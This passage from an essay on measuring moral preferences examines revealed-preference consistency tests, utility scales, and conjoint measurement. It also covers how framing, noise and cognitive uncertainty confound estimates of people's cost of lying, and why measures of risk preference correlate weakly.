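Of the 176 students, 18 broke GARP or a related axiom, but only three did so seriously. People choosing at random would have broken the axioms 78% of the time with 8 problems and 95% with 11. One of three simple rules fitted the choices of 43% of students: keep everything, give both people the same number of points, or give each token to whoever gets more from it.

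So people can trade a moral concern against money as consistently as they trade one purchase against another, which gives some support to the stable-cost view. But these students made all their choices in one setting. When tokens were worth the same to both people, the students gave away 23% on average. In two other studies with stricter anonymity, people gave 9% and 15%. Andreoni and Miller suggest that preferences may be consistent within a setting but shift with its features, including anonymity and framing.

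*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested a broader group of 1,182 Dutch adults. Each divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The consistency score, from 0 to 1, was the fraction of a person's budgets left after shrinking them just enough to remove the contradictions. In the token example, each outcome the student rejected and later chose would have used only a third of her tokens, so she would score 0.33.

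The Dutch adults scored 0.88 on average. Silverman (2015), a co-author, put the median at 0.93 and the bottom tenth below 0.68. A person whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, after the researchers accounted for income and education. But consistent choices aren't always sensible. Someone who put every point in the same account regardless of its price would score 1. When the researchers also penalised people for putting more points in the more expensive account, which was no likelier to pay out, the average fell to 0.73.

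A score of 0.88 is also hard to interpret. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) shows that a person with less stable preferences can get a higher score. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 14 of the 18 students who broke an axiom still scored 1, because a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction.

These methods could test framing directly. Choi and colleagues point out that choices can look perfectly consistent when utility depends on an extra variable, as long as that variable stays fixed. A person could therefore score 1 under both the bonus wording and the deduction wording while ranking the options differently in each. Researchers could score both sets of choices together and see how far the score falls. They would need a comparison group that faced the same wording twice, because more choices create more chances for contradiction.

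### From rankings to differences

We can't tell from a consistent ranking how far apart the options are. The Mohs scale of hardness, for example, gives a mineral a higher number than those it can scratch, so the gap in hardness between 9 and 10 needn't equal the gap between 2 and 3. Other tests of hardness do let us compare these gaps (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Measurement in Science*).

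Temperature is closer to what von Neumann and Morgenstern offered for utility. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, note that an ordinary thermometer determines neither the zero nor the unit. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is twice as warm only in Celsius. But a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30 on either scale. Similarly, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does

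v = αu + β

for any positive α and any β. In the earlier lottery example, lying cost the woman 0.4 of the distance between an honest $5 and an honest $10. Every version of her utility scale gives the same fraction. None gives an absolute amount of utility that she lost.

*Foundations of Measurement* (first volume 1971), by David Krantz, R. Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, develops a general theory of when numbers like these are justified. The theory starts with patterns that researchers can observe. For example, if one rod is longer than another, it should still be longer after we extend both by the same amount. When enough such patterns hold, we can assign the rods lengths that add when the rods are laid end to end, and we are free to choose only the unit. Some of the theory's conditions can't be tested directly, but observations can show the main ones to be false.

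Nobody can lay two lies end to end. In 1964 Luce and John Tukey published a way around this problem, called conjoint measurement, which uses rankings of options that combine two things. Here the two things could be money and lies. Imagine that a person makes these choices:

- $5 with a big lie over $2 with a small lie
- $9 with a small lie over $5 with the truth

For her, going from $2 to $5 makes up for telling a big lie instead of a small one, and going from $5 to $9 makes up for telling a small lie instead of the truth. Going from $2 to $9 should therefore make up for telling a big lie instead of the truth. If she would rather tell the truth for $2 than tell a big lie for $9, we can't explain her choices by giving each payment a value and subtracting a fixed amount for each size of lie. This could happen if her aversion to lying grows with the payment.

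Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, complains that psychologists rarely run such tests. He separates the scientific task of finding out whether something is a quantity from the practical task of estimating how much of it there is. Of the 44 books he found in a university's psychology library that defined measurement, 39 defined it roughly as assigning numbers to things by a rule, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens. By that definition, almost any scoring system counts as measurement. In physics, measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit, which assumes that such a ratio exists.

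An economist who fits a lying cost to data and reports $3.72 has completed the practical task of estimating it. But the estimate doesn't show that people weigh lies on a numerical scale, because the software would produce a figure even if they only sorted lies into harmless, bad and unthinkable.

One reply is that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Michell himself says that the evidence for treating temperature as a quantity is indirect. Treating a lying cost as a quantity could be justified in the same way, if it leads to numerical predictions that turn out to be right. For example, if a person needs $4 to tell a lie and, in a separate task, $3 to break a promise, she should need about $7 to do both. If she needs $4.50, the two costs don't simply add.

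### One switching point, several explanations

Even if lying costs are quantities within each wording, comparing them between wordings takes another step. Take a person who lies when

a × gain > c,

where a is how much each dollar matters to her and c is how much the lie bothers her. Under the bonus wording she starts lying when the gain passes $2.00. Under the deduction wording she starts at $1.25. At each switching point the two sides are equal, so c/a is 2 under the bonus wording and 1.25 under the deduction wording.

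We can set a to 1 and c to 2 under the bonus wording, because the unit is ours to choose. Her choices then leave open what happened under the deduction wording:

| Explanation | a under the deduction wording | c under the deduction wording | Least she would accept for ten minutes of typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie bothers her less | 1 | 1.25 | $3.00 |
| Money matters more | 1.6 | 2 | $1.88 |
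| Both change | 1.2 | 1.5 | $2.50 |

Every row fits her decisions about lying perfectly, since those decisions depend only on c/a. In the top row, her aversion to lying depends on the situation, while in the middle row it stays constant and she is loss averse. We have to hold something constant before "utility changed with the frame" can mean more than that her choices changed. We could assume a dollar is worth the same to her under both wordings and conclude that she minded the lie less, or assume the lie is equally bad under both and conclude that the dollar became more valuable to her.

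The last column shows how another task could help. Suppose that under the bonus wording, the least she would accept for ten minutes of dull typing is $3.00. The researcher then describes the pay for typing as money she will lose if she doesn't finish. If each dollar now matters 1.6 times as much to her, her minimum should fall to $1.88, but if only her attitude to the lie changed, it should stay at $3.00.

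This works only if the wording doesn't change how much she dislikes typing, and if it changes the value of a dollar equally in both tasks. Adding more tasks can't remove the first assumption, because if all her dislikes shrank by the same proportion, she would make the same choices as if money mattered more to her. But researchers could check whether her prices for typing, waiting and holding her hand in cold water all fall together. If only her price for lying fell, it would be odd to attribute this to the value of money.

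Some existing evidence on work and money suggests that *a* may not rise very much. Loss-framed pay barely raised productivity in the field experiments mentioned earlier, and most of Zeif and Yechiam's participants accepted an even bet that someone with strong loss aversion should refuse. However, none of these studies estimated *a* and *c* for the same person.

### When noise looks like a change in values

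Real people don't switch from honesty to lying at an exact price. In random choice models, such as the one mentioned earlier, the chance of lying rises smoothly with the gain:

chance of lying = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × gain − c)/s)),

where s is the amount of noise in her choices. When s is close to zero, she has an almost exact switching point. When s is large, her choices are close to a coin flip.

Now keep a at 1 and c at 2 under both wordings, but let the deduction wording confuse people, so that s rises from 0.5 to 2. The last column shows the lying cost that a researcher would infer for the deduction wording by assuming that the noise hadn't changed:

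| Gain from lying | Chance of lying, bonus wording | Chance of lying, deduction wording | Lying cost the researcher would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 12% | 38% | $1.25 |
| $2 | 50% | 50% | $2.00 |
| $3 | 88% | 62% | $2.75 |

A researcher who offered only $1 would conclude that the deduction wording had cut the lying cost from $2.00 to $1.25. One who offered only $3 would conclude that it had raised the cost to $2.75. Both would be wrong, because the wording only made people's answers less reliable. This error is most likely when an experiment offers a single prize, as many framing experiments do. Testing several prizes on both sides of the switching point would reveal it, because noise flattens the curve without moving its midpoint.

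Noise can also serve as the missing unit. If s stays at 0.5, the explanations in the earlier table predict different curves. At a gain of $2 under the deduction wording, the person lies 82% of the time if the lie bothers her less and 92% of the time if money matters more. We can then separate a from c without a typing task, but only if we assume that the wording doesn't change the noise.

That assumption looks doubtful. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 500 people to name the sure payment they valued as much as a lottery with a prize of $15 to $25. They then said how certain they were that their true valuation was within 50 cents of their answer, and in 83% of cases they expressed some doubt. When the same lottery came up again, people tended to report similar levels of doubt (a correlation of 0.70), and those with more doubt tended to change their valuations more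 (a correlation of 0.27).

The errors didn't cancel out. People with more doubt put too similar a value on likely and unlikely prizes, so they seemed fond of risk when the chance of winning was small and averse to it when the chance was large. One explanation is that an unsure person starts from a middling answer and moves only part of the way towards her true valuation:

answer = w × true valuation + (1 − w) × middling answer,

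where w is smaller for harder questions. The same could happen when researchers ask people for the lowest sum they would lie for. If the middling answer is $5 and w falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a person whose true price is $2 raises her answer from $2.60 to $3.50. One whose true price is $8 lowers hers from $7.40 to $6.50. A confusing wording could thus make some people look more honest and others less honest, with nobody's values changing.

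Enke and Graeber also made some lotteries harder to read, for example by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. People became less sure of their valuations, which moved further towards the middle. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, since the lottery is the same. The arithmetic is unlikely to have changed anyone's taste for risk. Cumulative prospect theory, which predicted lottery valuations so well in the comparisons above, accounts for the same pattern with its probability weights, so those weights may partly measure how hard a lottery is to evaluate.

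The study can't show that everyone who felt unsure had a true valuation. The question is worded as if they did, but someone who had never settled what a lottery was worth to her might also report doubt. Enke and Graeber designed the question to capture doubt from any source, including not knowing one's own preferences.

### Comparing methods and people

A die-roll task and a sender-receiver game can both give a lying cost in dollars, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Researchers have much more experience with this problem in studying attitudes to risk, which economists often describe by the shape of a utility function.

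Different measures of risk preference correlate only weakly with each other. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people. The measures included questions about willingness to take risks, questions about how often people do risky things, and choices between gambles. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Between different types of measure, it was about 0.1 or less.

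Part of the problem is that some measures are unreliable. A measure with no random error would have a reliability of 1. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.25 for tasks such as choosing gambles, and 0.18 for questions about how often people took ethical risks.

But unreliability doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could still correlate at about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25, if they reflected the same trait. The actual correlation is about a quarter of that. Differences in reliability also explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

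Different measures of a preference may still reflect something in common. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk preference. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations between different types of measure were only 0.03 to 0.13. Yet the researchers also found a general factor, a tendency that runs through many of the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61% of the variation their model explained. Its reliability was 0.85 among 109 people who took the tests again six months later. Combining many weak measures can therefore reveal a stable difference between people, much as a child's record over ten opportunities to cheat is more informative than her record over one. The combined measure ranks people better, but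 it doesn't provide a unit for comparing a person's aversion to lying in one task with her aversion in another.

Even if we could measure perfectly in dollars how much people mind lying, we couldn't tell how much a lie bothers one person compared with another. Ana, from the earlier example, lies for anything above $2, and Bea for anything above $6. Bea may mind lying three times as much, or they may mind it equally and each dollar may matter three times as much to Ana because she is poorer. This is the same c/a problem, but between two people instead of two wordings. A typing task helps less here because Ana and Bea may not dislike typing equally.

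An economist can predict what Ana and Bea will do without knowing which of them would feel worse after lying. If each is offered $4 to lie, Ana will accept and Bea will refuse.
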